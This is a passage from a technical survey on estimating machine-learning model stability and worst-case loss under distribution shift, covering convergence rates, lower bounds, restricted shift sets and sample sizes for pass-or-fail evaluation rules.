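
### What the upper bounds guarantee

The plug-in estimator gives the upper bound in the minimax result. Namkoong and colleagues bound its error by the largest gap between the sample average of exp(λR) and its true mean, over all λ from 0 to σ − a/y. Using a power β between 1 and 2 for which exp(λR)^β has a finite mean, they get an error of order n^(1/β − 1). When exp(λR) has a finite variance, β can be 2, which gives the parametric rate n^(−1/2). Otherwise β must stay below σ/λ, and moving it close to that limit as n grows gives n^(−a/(σy)) times powers of log n.

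The two cases are Theorems 1 and 2 in the first version of the paper, and Theorems 2 and 3 in the revision. The new bounds hold for the whole class of distributions at once. In 1989 Feuerverger found roughly the same rate for a single fixed distribution, under stronger assumptions about the regularity of its tail.

The proof does not fully cover the plug-in estimator, because it compares the sample with the truth only for λ up to σ − a/y, while the estimator searches over every λ. With eight exponential losses and a threshold y = 3, about two thirds of samples have no loss above the threshold and give an infinite estimate, although the theorem covers this case and allows any failure probability. The unrestricted estimator has infinite expected error at every sample size, because a sample with no loss above y always has positive probability.

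Limiting the search to λ ≤ σ − a/y repairs the argument. The minimax rate still holds, because it requires only that some estimator achieve it. However, a tester now has to supply σ and a. With 1,000 cases and a threshold of 3, the restriction makes little difference, because almost every sample contains losses above 3. At a threshold of 9, about 88% of samples of 1,000 exponential losses contain no loss above the threshold. For those samples, the unrestricted estimate is infinite, while the restricted estimate is typically around 6.5, compared with a true stability of 5.8.

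The bounds describe how quickly the error shrinks as the sample grows, and they are far too loose for a confidence interval. At a threshold of 3 with a = 0.9 and 1,000 cases, the 95% bound on the error is about 7,000 times an unspecified constant, whereas the stability of the exponential loss is 0.90. Below the point where the rate changes, a tester can instead use the standard error calculated from the mean squared weight. Above that point, the weights have no finite variance, so the usual normal approximation does not apply.

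Namkoong and colleagues also simulated the estimator on exponential losses, with thresholds of 1.8, 2 and 2.2 times the average and between 1,000 and 40,000 cases. The error was larger at higher thresholds. The predicted exponents at the two ends of the threshold range are 0.50 and 0.45, so the 40-fold increase in cases should reduce the error by factors of 6.3 and 5.3. A simulation with only 40 runs can barely distinguish these rates, and this one does not reach the thresholds where the theory predicts severe problems.

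They report that an estimator based on a kernel density estimate, which smooths each observed loss into a small normal curve, converges much more slowly than the plug-in estimator. Smoothing with bandwidth h is equivalent to adding independent normal noise to the losses, which multiplies the average of exp(λR) by exp(λ²h²/2). With their bandwidth of 0.1 and a λ of 0.5, this should lower the stability estimate by only about 0.001. The large difference in their plots probably comes from how they computed the smoothed version, for example by integrating numerically over a tail, so it is weak evidence that the plug-in estimator converges faster.

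### Two distributions that samples can barely tell apart

Namkoong and colleagues use Le Cam's two-point method to prove that no estimator can avoid the slow rate. They construct two distributions that are identical over the range of losses a sample is likely to contain. Up to a cut-off x₀, both have the density of a Gamma distribution with rate σ and a shape slightly above a. Beyond x₀, one keeps the Gamma density, while the other has a density proportional to exp(−σx)/x, scaled so that both put the same total probability there. The cut-off is about (log n)/σ, so only about one case in n exceeds it.

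A simplified pair starts from the exponential distribution with σ = 1. It meets the conditions of the class for a threshold of 3 and a = 0.9. With 1,000 cases, the cut-off is 6.9, and 37% of samples contain no loss above it. These samples are equally likely under both distributions. Even a loss above the cut-off does little to distinguish them, because their tails have similar shapes.

At λ = 2/3, the average of exp(λR) is 3 for the exponential distribution, and losses above 6.9 contribute 0.30 of that. For the other distribution they contribute 0.25, so its average is about 2.95. The logarithms of these averages differ by 0.016, and the second distribution is more stable by at least that amount. Every estimator therefore has at least an 18% probability of being wrong by at least 0.008 about the stability of one of the two distributions.

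The table shows how this gap shrinks as the cut-off moves outward with the sample size.

| Cases | Cut-off | Share of the worst shift above the cut-off | Gap in stability, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 10% | 0.016 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 1% | 0.0010 |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 0.1% | 0.00007 |

Each thousandfold increase in data would reduce an error of order n^(−1/2) by a factor of 32. The gap here falls by a factor of 16 and then 14, approaching the factor of 10 for n^(−1/3). Starting from a shape close to 0.9 instead of 1 lowers the exponent to 0.3.

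The formal lower bound applies only at much larger sample sizes. For a threshold of 3 and a = 0.9, its conditions require more than 10^15 cases for the estimator to have a failure probability of at least 1/4. In the simplified pair, the mechanism is already present at 1,000 cases, but its effect is about as small as ordinary sampling error. The lower bound therefore establishes how the problem scales, but provides little information about the unavoidable error with a few thousand cases.

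When σy is below 2a, rare losses matter less than common ones, and the difficult pair is different. One distribution is exponential with rate σ. The other has rate σ(1 + ω) up to a cut-off and rate σ beyond it, with ω of order 1/√n. At 1,000 cases and a failure probability of 1/4, ω is about 3%, so the second distribution's common losses are about 3% lower, which is hard to detect. Comparing the two proves that n^(−1/2) is the best possible convergence rate in that range. At a threshold of 1.5, the theorem applies to samples of 225 or more cases.

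A tester can avoid the slow rate by assuming a smaller class of loss distributions. If the loss is known to be exactly exponential, its average determines its distribution, so the tester can estimate stability from the sample average. For a true average of 1, a threshold y and n cases, the standard error is (y − 1)/√n, or 0.06 for a threshold of 3 with 1,000 cases. But the tester cannot confirm from the sample that the distribution stays exponential beyond the largest observed loss. Namkoong and colleagues reject such parametric assumptions because they consider them unrealistic and because the assumptions restrict which shifts the measure can cover.

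### Lighter tails and an unknown tail rate

The exponent a/(σy) falls as σ rises, so at a fixed threshold a lighter tail makes stability harder to estimate. At y = 3 and a = 0.9, raising σ from 1 to 2 halves the exponent from 0.3 to 0.15, and halving the error then takes about 100 times as many cases rather than about 10 times as many. Large losses are rarer when the tail is lighter, so a sample contains fewer of the cases that the worst shift would make common.

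The difficulty arises because changing σ also changes the average loss. An exponential loss with σ = 2 has an average of 0.5, so a threshold of 3 is six times the average, compared with three times when σ = 1. If the tester doubles σ and halves the threshold, the rate stays the same because this only changes the units of the loss.

The theorems assume that σ is known and fixed for the whole class. Namkoong and colleagues claim that without this assumption, no estimator's error can shrink faster than 1/log n, even if the class contains just two distributions, with tails like exp(−σx) and exp(−σ(1 − 1/log n)x). Halving the error would then require squaring the number of cases, for example from 1,000 to a million. To support the claim, they cite a 1992 result by Hall, Teugels and Vanmarcke that 1/log n is the minimax rate for estimating σ itself. Losses in a sample of size n rarely exceed (log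 n)/σ, and below that value the two tails differ by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7.

Stability is not necessarily as hard to estimate as σ, because the plug-in formula does not contain σ. If both distributions satisfy the second and third conditions, each with its own σ, then λ* stays a fixed distance below both tail rates and the upper-bound argument still applies. Replacing σ by σ(1 − 1/log n) changes n^(−a/(σy)) by at most a constant factor, so the error still shrinks as a power of n. The claim, which Namkoong and colleagues state without proof, therefore cannot hold for such a pair.

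It becomes plausible when λ* can reach σ. Suppose the density is proportional to exp(−σx)/x³ for losses above 1. The average of exp(σR) is then finite, and for any threshold above 2 the dual formula reaches its maximum at λ = σ, which gives

I_y = σy − log E_P[exp(σR)].

Here the answer depends directly on σ, so an error in σ becomes an error in stability. The first and third conditions exclude such losses. Fixing σ in advance is therefore less important to the theorem than keeping λ* away from σ.

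### Losses with a maximum

Error rates and other bounded losses fall outside the class, because E_P[exp(σR)] is finite for every σ. The weights of the worst shift then have a maximum too, and their variance is finite at any threshold below the maximum loss. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, with an error rate e, the standard error of estimated stability is approximately

(y − e)/√(e(1 − e)n).

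For an error rate of 0.10, a threshold of 0.30 and 1,000 cases, stability is 0.154 with a standard error of 0.021. The convergence rate is also parametric at thresholds of 0.50 and 0.90.

The 2024 revision adds a result that gives the parametric rate for all losses with tails lighter than exponential, including normal and bounded ones, when λ* is below a fixed limit. The rate is correct for any given such loss, but the constant can be enormous. If the loss is normally distributed and the threshold is t standard deviations above the mean, the standard error is √(exp(t²) − 1)/√n.

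| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average | True stability | Cases needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 170 |
| 2 | 2 | 5,400 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 810,000 |
| 4 | 8 | 890 million |

A parametric rate therefore does not make stability easy to estimate at high thresholds. The revision also claims that one constant covers every distribution in the new class. This cannot be right, because limiting λ* does not limit t, so the class contains normal losses for which the standard error is arbitrarily large. The claim holds for losses between 0 and 1, because exp(λR) then has a fixed maximum for each λ.

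For error rates, the limit on λ* acts as a minimum error rate. At a threshold of 0.30, a limit of 3.75 excludes models with error rates below about 1%. Some minimum is necessary because a model with an error rate of 0.001 makes no errors in 37% of samples of 1,000 cases. In those samples the plug-in estimate is infinite, although the true stability is 1.46.

No other estimator can solve this problem for nearly perfect models. If one model averages one error in n cases and another averages two, their stabilities at a threshold of 0.30 differ by about 0.30 × log 2 ≈ 0.21, whatever the value of n. Any test that uses n cases to tell them apart is wrong at least a third of the time for one of the two models, so every estimator is off by 0.10 or more at least that often for one of them. If the class includes all positive error rates, the minimax error therefore does not shrink as n grows.

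### When the conditional risk has to be fitted

The theorems also assume that the tester observes the loss whose distribution shifts. In the healthcare experiment, that loss was the conditional risk, which Namkoong and colleagues had to estimate. According to the revision, they used 80% of the 2015 data to train each classifier, 10% to calibrate its probabilities, 5% to fit the conditional risk with a random forest, and the last 5% to compute stability.

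Treating fitted risks as if they were observed can understate the uncertainty severely. Suppose a tester has 2,000 graded cases for model B and knows which groups are hard. At the 15% threshold B's stability is 0.223, and λ* is 6.93. If the tester knew the error rates of 25% and 5% exactly, the only uncertainty would come from the mix of groups in the sample, and the standard error would be 0.017. Estimating the error rates from the same cases adds

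λ* × (standard error of the expected loss on the worst shift) = 6.93 × 0.0112 ≈ 0.077.

The combined standard error is 0.079, nearly five times the first figure. An approximate 95% interval for B's stability is 0.07 to 0.38. Namkoong and colleagues gave no standard errors for the healthcare classifiers, so the gap of 0.07 between LightGBM and the random forest is not enough to tell which is more stable.

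Fitting can also bias the estimate. The random errors in μ̂ that inflate the plug-in estimate of worst-case risk also lower the stability estimate. Model A has infinite stability at a threshold of 12%, but with 200 graded cases per group, at least one of its ten observed error rates is 12% or higher in about nine samples out of ten. The estimate is then finite, typically around 0.6. Smoothing too much biases the estimate upwards, because a fit that pulls every group towards the average underestimates the highest risks and makes a fragile model look stable.

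*A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (2021) studies a similar problem, finding the smallest change in the population, measured by KL divergence, that would overturn a claim about the average effect of a treatment. If the effect is τ(0) in one group and τ(1) in another, the average effect is zero when the second group's share is −τ(0)/(τ(1) − τ(0)). For effects of −1 and 3, this share is 25%. Like B's error rates, the effects have to be estimated, and when they are close together, a small error in either can change the critical share a lot.

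The debiasing idea of Li and colleagues suggests a remedy for stability too. On held-out cases, the tester can subtract from the plug-in estimate

λ̂ × average of ŵ(Z)(R − μ̂(Z)),

where ŵ and λ̂ come from the fitted worst shift. A small error in μ̂ changes the plug-in estimate and this correction by amounts that cancel to first order. For bounded losses and a limited λ*, the remaining bias is of the order of the squared error in μ̂, so it would be negligible if that error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4).

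The revision by Namkoong and colleagues neither uses such a correction nor extends the minimax theorems to fitted risks. The correction also has limits. For model A at the 12% threshold, the held-out error rate on the supposedly worst groups is 10% instead of 12%, and the typical estimate rises from about 0.6 to about 2. The true stability is infinite, so the estimate moves in the right direction, but a first-order correction cannot make up the difference.

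## Limiting which parts of the distribution may change

Worst-case loss and stability both describe the most damaging shift the tester allows, and that shift may produce a population that would never occur in practice. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives the example of a model that diagnoses a disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. If test ordering can change freely, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

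Guarding against every shift of a given size can also make an estimate nearly useless. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, consider normally distributed measurements with a standard deviation of 1 and a target population within a KL divergence ρ of the source. A shift of that size can move the mean by √(2ρ), so they widen the usual 95% confidence interval to

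sample average ± (1.96/√n + √(2ρ)).

With 900 cases and ρ = 0.02, sampling error contributes 0.065 and the possible shift contributes 0.2. More cases reduce only the first term. The interval is slightly wider than necessary because the target mean cannot be at both extremes at once, so replacing 1.96 with 1.64 would still give 95% coverage here.

Most replies to this objection restrict the shifts that the tester allows, while one gives up the worst case altogether.

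### Fixing some variables and letting others shift

Subbaswamy and colleagues divide the variables into three sets. The immutable variables U keep their distribution. The mutable variables Z may change their distribution given U. The dependent variables V make up the rest, and they respond to U and Z in the same way as before. The source distribution then factors into

P(U) · P(Z | U) · P(V | U, Z),

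and only the middle factor may change. For test ordering, U could contain a patient's demographics and disease status, Z records whether the doctor orders the test, and V includes the result.

The estimand is the highest average loss over subpopulations that contain the same share α of cases at every value of U. Without this constraint on U, it would be the worst-case subpopulation risk W_α. With it, the tester has to find the worst share α separately among each kind of patient, and the dual formula becomes

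E_P[ η(U) + (1/α)(μ(U, Z) − η(U))₊ ].

The cut-off η is now a function of U instead of a single number. Its value at each U is the (1 − α)-quantile of the conditional risk among cases with that U.

Suppose the ten groups of the running example lie in two regions of five groups each, and both of model B's hard groups are in the north. If the regions keep their sizes, the worst fifth of the population must contain a fifth of each region. In the north, these are all hard cases, with an error rate of 25%. In the south, the error rate is 5% whichever cases the tester picks. The worst-case error rate is therefore 15% instead of 25%.

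| What may change | B's error rate on the worst 20% | Smallest KL divergence that reaches 12% | Smallest KL divergence that reaches 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes of all ten groups | 25% | 0.061 | 0.223 |
| Sizes of groups within each region | 15% | 0.092 | 0.458 |
| Sizes of the two regions only | 13% | 0.316 | infinite |

Fixing the regions helps here because B's errors are concentrated in one region. If each region had one hard group, the worst 20% would again have an error rate of 25%.

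The lower figures hold only if the assumption behind them does. If the north grows, B can do worse than the second row indicates. Interpreting the shift as a change in policy, such as a hospital ordering more tests, also requires assuming that U contains enough variables to adjust for anything that influences both the ordering of tests and what happens afterwards.

Estimation is also harder, because the tester has to fit the cut-off accurately at every value of U, and the data may include too few patients of a rare kind to do this.

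### Test ordering and a sepsis model

Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the method to a random forest that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data came from 278,947 emergency visits at one hospital, and 2.1% of the patients had sepsis. They evaluated the model on 10,000 held-out patients, treating demographics and disease status as immutable and letting test ordering shift.

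To check the estimates, they used data from a second hospital with similar patients, where doctors ordered the test for 23% of patients instead of 11%. In the first hospital's data, the worst subpopulation had an ordering rate of 23% when its share was 39%. They therefore expected the model's accuracy at the second hospital to be no lower than the worst-case estimate for that share. The model was less accurate there than at the first hospital, and its accuracy was roughly equal to the estimate, well within the 95% confidence interval.

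This is encouraging, but the average ordering rate alone does not justify the expectation. A share of 39% covers the second hospital only if, for every kind of patient, neither being tested nor going untested becomes more than 1/0.39 ≈ 2.6 times as common. A hospital could double its overall rate while testing some kinds of patient five times as often.

Accuracy is also insensitive to missed cases when a disease is this rare. Because 2.1% of patients have sepsis under every allowed shift, missing all of them would lower accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points. A loss that penalised missed cases more heavily would better reflect the danger of missing them.

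A second random forest, trained to be robust to changes in test ordering, had higher worst-case accuracy than the first. The difference was significant for shares of 10% or less. At 10%, the estimate depends on only about 21 patients with sepsis, so it is weak evidence of how well either model detects the disease.

Subbaswamy and colleagues also compared the first model with qSOFA, a simple warning score that doctors already use. The model was more accurate than qSOFA on the model's worst subpopulations of every size, so they conclude that it is safe relative to standard care under a variety of ordering patterns. This does not quite follow, because qSOFA could do better on some other subpopulation. A tester can check for this by using the difference between the two losses as R and estimating its worst case.

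In the smaller worst-case subpopulations, test orders were less closely correlated with sepsis, so the model should do worst at hospitals where doctors test widely instead of selectively. Even so, doubling the ordering rate lowered the model's accuracy only slightly.

### One variable at a time

A tester who does not know which variables will shift can try each of them in turn. Gupta and Rothenhäusler define a variable-specific s-value for this purpose. Like the basic s-value, it equals exp(−KL) for the smallest shift that reaches the threshold. But only the distribution of one variable X_j may change, and everything else keeps its distribution given X_j. If m_j(X_j) is the average loss given X_j and the threshold y is above the average loss, then

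s_j = inf over λ ≥ 0 of E_P[exp(λ(m_j(X_j) − y))].

The last row of the table of regions is an example. B's average error rate is 13% in the north and 5% in the south, so the s-value for region is exp(−0.316) ≈ 0.73 at a threshold of 12%. At a threshold of 15% it is 0, because changing the sizes of the regions cannot raise the error rate above 13%.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler used the measure to study an American employment programme that randomly assigned 722 people to training or a control group. On average, the programme raised later earnings by an estimated $820 (standard error $492). A shift in any one of five variables could reverse the sign of this effect. The effect was most sensitive to age, education and earlier earnings, and less sensitive to the two variables for race and ethnicity.

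Such a result also suggests which data to collect about a new population. If the effect depends on age, a researcher can find out the average age there and reweight the original participants to match it, choosing the weights with the smallest KL divergence. Gupta and Rothenhäusler tested this on two parts of the data with very different estimated effects, a gain of $1,637 and a loss of $848. They started with the second part, added between 5% and 30% of the first, and predicted the effect among the remaining people. Matching the averages of the three most sensitive variables gave a smaller error than using the original estimate unchanged.

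Checking variables separately can miss a joint shift. Suppose that half of a model's users are old and half live in rural areas, independently of each other. The model errs on 40% of cases from old rural users and on no others, so its error rate is 10%. Changing only the age distribution, or only the share of rural users, can raise this to 20% at most. Neither reaches a threshold of 30%, so both s-values are 0. Changing both together can raise the error rate to 40%, and the s-value for the joint shift is 0.58.

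### Shifts described by a few parameters

Fixing some variables does not always rule out implausible populations. In a simulation by Thams and colleagues, doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. An evaluator who fixes disease status and looks for the worst 20% can select only tested patients from the healthy group and only untested patients from the sick group, which again describes a hospital that tests only the healthy.

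They instead use a few parameters to describe how a conditional distribution may move. If p is the current probability that a doctor orders a test for some kind of patient, the new probability p_δ satisfies

log[p_δ/(1 − p_δ)] = log[p/(1 − p)] + δ.

Setting δ = 1 raises the testing rate from 27% to 50% among healthy patients and from 73% to 88% among sick ones. If each group has its own parameter, the two rates can move independently. The tester then looks for the parameters within a limit, such as |δ| ≤ 2, at which the model performs worst. The method works for any categorical variable, and for continuous variables whose conditional distribution belongs to an exponential family, such as the normal.

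Each δ implies a likelihood ratio, so a tester could reweight the source cases and search for the δ with the highest loss. But large weights make the estimate noisy, and the search can get stuck at a value that is not the true maximum. Thams and colleagues therefore use a quadratic approximation, which for a single parameter is

E_δ[R] ≈ E_P[R] + gδ + ½hδ².

For a mutable variable M that is 0 or 1, the slope g is the average covariance between R and M given the fixed variables. The curvature h is the average covariance between R and the squared deviation of M from its conditional mean. A tester can estimate both without computing weights. When there are many parameters, standard algorithms can quickly maximize a quadratic function within a fixed distance of zero.

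For model B, let M indicate whether a case is hard. Then g = 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.032 and h = 0.032 × 0.6 = 0.0192.

| δ | Share of hard cases | B's error rate | Quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 13.1% | 13.2% |
| 1.39 | 50% | 15.0% | 15.3% |
| 2 | 65% | 18.0% | 19.2% |
| 3 | 83% | 21.7% | 27.2% |

The last approximation is impossible, since B's error rate cannot exceed 25%. Thams and colleagues prove that the approximation error is at most ½δ² times the largest change in h between no shift and the full shift. At δ = 1.39 this bound is 1.8 percentage points, compared with an actual error of 0.3. Calculating the bound requires the curvature under the shifted distributions, so one cannot tell from the quadratic alone when it has become unreliable. More data would not reduce the approximation error.

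They tested the method on a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated images of faces, so they could create new images for any shift and measure the true accuracy. The shifts had 31 parameters, which controlled how attributes such as baldness and lipstick depended on age and gender. The table shows averages over 100 simulations. Without a shift, the classifier's accuracy was 91.2%.

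| Method used to find the worst shift | Accuracy predicted by the method | True accuracy under that shift |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic approximation | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Reweighting | 82.1% | 88.9% |

The quadratic approximation found a more damaging shift than reweighting did in 96 of the 100 simulations and predicted the shift's effect more accurately. Reweighting probably did worse because its search over 31 parameters favoured shifts whose estimated loss was too high by chance.

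The tester has to observe the relevant variables and decide how they can change. In the experiment, the relations between attributes could change, but the appearance of a face with given attributes could not. Thams and colleagues warn that a low worst-case loss can create false confidence if the chosen shifts leave out an important change that could really occur.

### Moving cases as well as reweighting them

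All the methods above reweight cases that P already produces. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, also let the inputs take new values, for example because of measurement errors. Their stability measure is the lowest total cost of raising the expected loss to the threshold. Each case can move to a new input and receive a new weight w, as long as the average weight stays at 1. The cost for one case is

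θ₁ · w · (squared distance moved) + θ₂ · (w log w − w + 1).

The parameter θ₁ sets the penalty for moving cases, and θ₂ sets the penalty for reweighting them. If θ₁ is infinite, no case can move, and the measure equals θ₂ times the KL stability from the earlier sections. If θ₂ is infinite, cases can move but cannot be reweighted. Blanchet and colleagues keep 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ constant, so lowering one penalty raises the other.

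Suppose that a classifier errs on 10% of cases. Another 20% are correct but borderline, at a squared distance of 0.5 from the nearest input that the classifier would get wrong, and the rest are far from any such input. Set the error threshold to 30% and the penalty weights for reweighting and moving cases to 1. Reaching the threshold by reweighting alone gives a penalty of 0.154, while moving all the borderline cases gives 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10. The combination with the smallest penalty, 0.087, increases the weight of the existing errors by about 55% and moves about three quarters of the borderline cases.

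Unlike unrestricted reweighting, this measure can distinguish two models with the same error rate even when each answer is scored only as right or wrong. The model with fewer borderline cases is more stable.

A dual formula again reduces the outer problem to a search over one number h:

stability = sup over h ≥ 0 of { hy − θ₂ log E_P[exp(L_h/θ₂)] }.

For each case, L_h is the maximum of h times the loss minus θ₁ times the squared distance, over all inputs the case could move to. Finding this maximum for a neural network is like searching for an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that the network gets wrong. If the search misses the maximum, the computed L_h is too low and the model looks more stable than it is.

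Blanchet and colleagues compared three ways of training a neural network to predict income, and two of them protected mainly against the kind of change they were designed for. Adversarial training, which prepares a model for altered inputs, gave the most stable model when moving cases carried a low penalty. A method that gives more weight to cases with high losses did best when reweighting carried a low penalty.

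They also measured stability when only one input variable could move. The indicator for American Indian was among the five most sensitive variables for both a neural network and a logistic regression. The neural network was 82% accurate overall but only 72% accurate for the racial group on which it did worst. Adversarial training that altered only this indicator raised accuracy for that group more than training that altered all the racial indicators did.

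The results depend on how the tester measures distance. For example, recording age in months instead of years multiplies squared differences in age by 144. The method also assumes that a case keeps its label when its input changes, which is reasonable for a small measurement error but doubtful for a large change in income or health.

### Treating the shift as random

The worst shift can be very different from a typical one. Thams and colleagues drew 400 random shifts of the same size as one of the worst shifts they had found for the face classifier, and the classifier was more accurate under all 400 than under that worst shift.

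Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022), in *Calibrated inference*, argue that the small errors of ordinary data collection are not adversarial, and they treat the shift as random. In their model, the source P is a random perturbation of the target Q. To construct it, divide Q into m slices of equal probability, multiply the probability of each slice by an independent random weight, and rescale the total to 1. Let v be the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In large samples, the average loss is then approximately normal around E_Q[R], and its usual standard error grows by a factor κ, where

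κ² = 1 + v²n/m.

Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% under Q and the tester has 900 cases from P. With 300 slices and v = 1, κ is 2. The standard error rises from 0.01 to 0.02, and a 95% interval centred on 10% widens from about 8–12% to about 6–14%.

If the random weights follow an exponential distribution, the KL divergence between P and Q is about 0.42 in this example. Yet the error rates under P and Q typically differ by only 1.7 percentage points, because the random increases and decreases in weight mostly cancel. The most damaging reweighting with the same divergence would raise an error rate of 10% to about 46%.

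The factor κ is the same whatever quantity the tester averages. Jeong and Rothenhäusler derive this from a symmetry assumption, under which the perturbation treats all parts of the population alike. A tester can therefore estimate κ from one data set by comparing several estimators that would give the same answer with unlimited data from Q. If these estimators differ twice as much as sampling error predicts, κ is about 2. The tester can then use the same factor in an interval for the loss.

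The symmetry assumption rules out the kind of shift that hurts model B most. With 300 slices and v = 1, the share of hard cases has a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points around its original 20%, so an increase to 50% would be 13 standard deviations. The assumption suits shifts that accumulate from many small sampling problems, but not the shift that occurs when a company starts to serve a new kind of customer.

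### Convergence rates

Only two of these methods have a proven rate of convergence. The table also includes the version of transport-based stability in which cases cannot move.

| Quantity | Result as the sample grows | Matching lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case over conditional shifts | Error of order n^(−1/2), if the fitted functions converge fast enough | Yes, by a two-point argument |
| Variable-specific s-value | Converges to the true value, with no rate | No |
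| Worst case over a parametric set | Bound on the quadratic approximation only | No |
| Transport-based stability, reweighting only | Same rates as KL stability | Yes, for the Gamma-like class |
| Transport-based stability with movement | Results on the dual formula and its computation only | No |
| Average loss under random shifts | Error of order n^(−1/2), if the perturbation shrinks at the same rate | No |

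Subbaswamy and colleagues prove only an upper bound. But if U is constant, their estimand is W_α, so the two-point lower bound for W_α also applies and the exponent cannot improve.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler's rate depends on the number of slices growing in proportion to the number of cases, which makes the perturbation smaller as the sample grows. If the number of slices stays at 300, increasing the sample from 900 to 90,000 cases lowers the standard error only from 0.020 to 0.017.

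Where no rate has been proved, convergence may still be fast in simple cases. If a variable takes only a few values and the threshold lies well inside the range that shifts in that variable can produce, the variable-specific s-value is a smooth function of a few averages, so its estimate converges at the parametric rate. If a parametric shift changes the log-odds of one binary variable by δ, no weight exceeds exp(|δ|), so reweighting with known log-odds estimates the loss for that δ at the parametric rate. Continuous variables are harder because the tester must first fit a conditional mean or a conditional distribution.

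Letting cases move may make stability easier to estimate. In the experiments of Blanchet and colleagues, the estimates varied more between samples as the penalty on movement increased. Reweighting alone can put most of the weight on a few cases with very high losses, whereas movement spreads the change over many cases.

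## Using the estimates in formal evaluation procedures

A convergence rate describes how estimation error shrinks as the sample grows, but a regulator or buyer has to decide whether to accept a particular model. Suppose a buyer requires a model to err on at most 30% of cases in the worst fifth of the population. Model B meets this requirement because its true error rate there is 25%. But the buyer has only a sample, and so needs a rule that rarely accepts a model whose true rate is above 30%.

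### A pass-or-fail rule

Before looking at any results, the tester writes down:

1. the core attributes Z, here membership of the ten groups
2. the estimand, here the error rate on the worst 20% of the population
3. the limit, here 30%
4. the error probability, here at most a 5% chance of passing a model that exceeds the limit
5. the number of cases and how to draw them

The tester then grades cases that played no part in training the model, since the methods of Li and colleagues assume that the two sets of data are independent. The model passes only if an upper confidence bound on the estimand is within the limit. In large samples this means

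estimate + 1.645 × (standard error) ≤ limit,

where 1.645 corresponds to an error probability of 5%.

A sample of 2,000 cases contains about 400 from B's two hard groups. If B errs on 100 of these, the estimate is 0.25, the standard error is √(0.1875/400) ≈ 0.0217, and the upper bound is 0.286. B passes at a limit of 30% and fails at 28%, although its true error rate is below both limits.

This calculation assumes that the two hard groups are known in advance. If the tester fixed only the ten groups and picks the worst two from the results, the tester will almost certainly pick the right ones for B, because the 20-point gap between hard and easy groups is nearly six times its standard error. With smaller gaps, the tester could pick the wrong groups and report too low a bound. A safer method is to compute a bound for each group with an error probability of 0.5%, so that all ten hold together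 with probability at least 95%, and average the two highest. This gives about 0.329 for B, which is above 30%, so B fails. Naming the hard groups beforehand, for example from an earlier test, therefore lowers B's bound by about four percentage points.

Choosing Z after seeing the results invalidates the error probability. Suppose a tester tries five definitions of Z, the model's true error rate is exactly at the limit under each, and the five results are independent. The chance of at least one pass is then 23% instead of 5%. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, likewise recommends defining what an evaluation measures before running it. This definition also limits the claims that the results can support.

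The choice between an upper and a lower confidence bound determines who bears the risk of a small sample. If a model fails only when the lower bound exceeds the limit, a developer could improve the odds of passing by testing less. A model that errs on 33% of the cases in its worst fifth would pass a test of 2,000 cases about 65% of the time, and a test of 200 cases about 93% of the time. With the upper bound, the same model would pass the larger test less than 1% of the time, and a developer who wants to pass has a reason to collect more data.

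### How many cases the rule needs

A good model can fail because the sample is too small. The table shows how often B would pass at different limits, given that its true error rate on the worst fifth is 25%.

| Limit on the worst 20% | Chance that B passes with 2,000 cases | Cases needed for a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 14% | 81,500 |
| 28% | 39% | 9,300 |
| 30% | 74% | 3,400 |
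| 35% | over 99% | 900 |

The required number of cases depends mostly on how far the model's true error rate is from the limit. These figures use a normal approximation, which is slightly inaccurate. At a limit of 30%, the rule allows up to 105 errors in 400 hard cases, and a model whose true error rate is exactly 30% passes a little more than 5% of the time. An exact binomial calculation would lower the maximum to 104 errors.

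Estimating the worst fifth as precisely as the average takes far more data. With 2,000 cases, B's average error rate has a standard error of 0.0064. Reaching the same standard error for the worst fifth takes about 22,900 cases, because only one case in five comes from a hard group and the loss varies more in those groups. If the tester knows the hard groups and can draw cases from them directly, about 4,600 cases are enough.

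Li and colleagues advise choosing α partly by the size of the data set relative to the complexity of Z. This is sensible for precision but can conflict with the purpose of the test. If a buyer has to protect a group that makes up 5% of users, raising α to 20% because the sample is small changes the claim and may leave that group unprotected.

A buyer can also set a minimum stability, for example by requiring that no shift with a KL divergence below 0.11 raises the error rate to 15%. B's estimated stability at a 15% error rate is 0.223. With known group sizes and 2,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.077, so a symmetric 95% lower bound is about 0.10 and B fails. Because worst-case loss and stability are inverse functions, the tester can instead compute an upper bound on the worst-case error rate at each divergence. That bound reaches 15% at a divergence of about 0.12, so B passes. Neither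 calculation is exact, but the symmetric interval is less reliable because stability is a strongly curved function of the error rates. Since the two methods can give different results, the protocol should name the method in advance.

### Tests that are too small for any method

The sample sizes above belong to one particular rule, and a developer could object that a cleverer method needs fewer cases. A lower bound answers this objection. Suppose a draft standard proposes 2,000 cases to separate models that err on 25% of the two hard groups from models that err on 26%, with a 5% chance of error either way. The KL divergence between the two models is about 0.00026 for a hard case and zero for an easy one, which averages to D ≈ 0.000052 per case. By Le Cam's method and Pinsker's inequality,

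worst error probability ≥ ½(1 − √(nD/2)) ≈ 0.38.

Every method is therefore wrong at least 38% of the time on one of the two models, so the committee can reject the proposal without collecting any data. By the same formula, at least 31,000 cases are necessary, but even the best test needs about 103,000.

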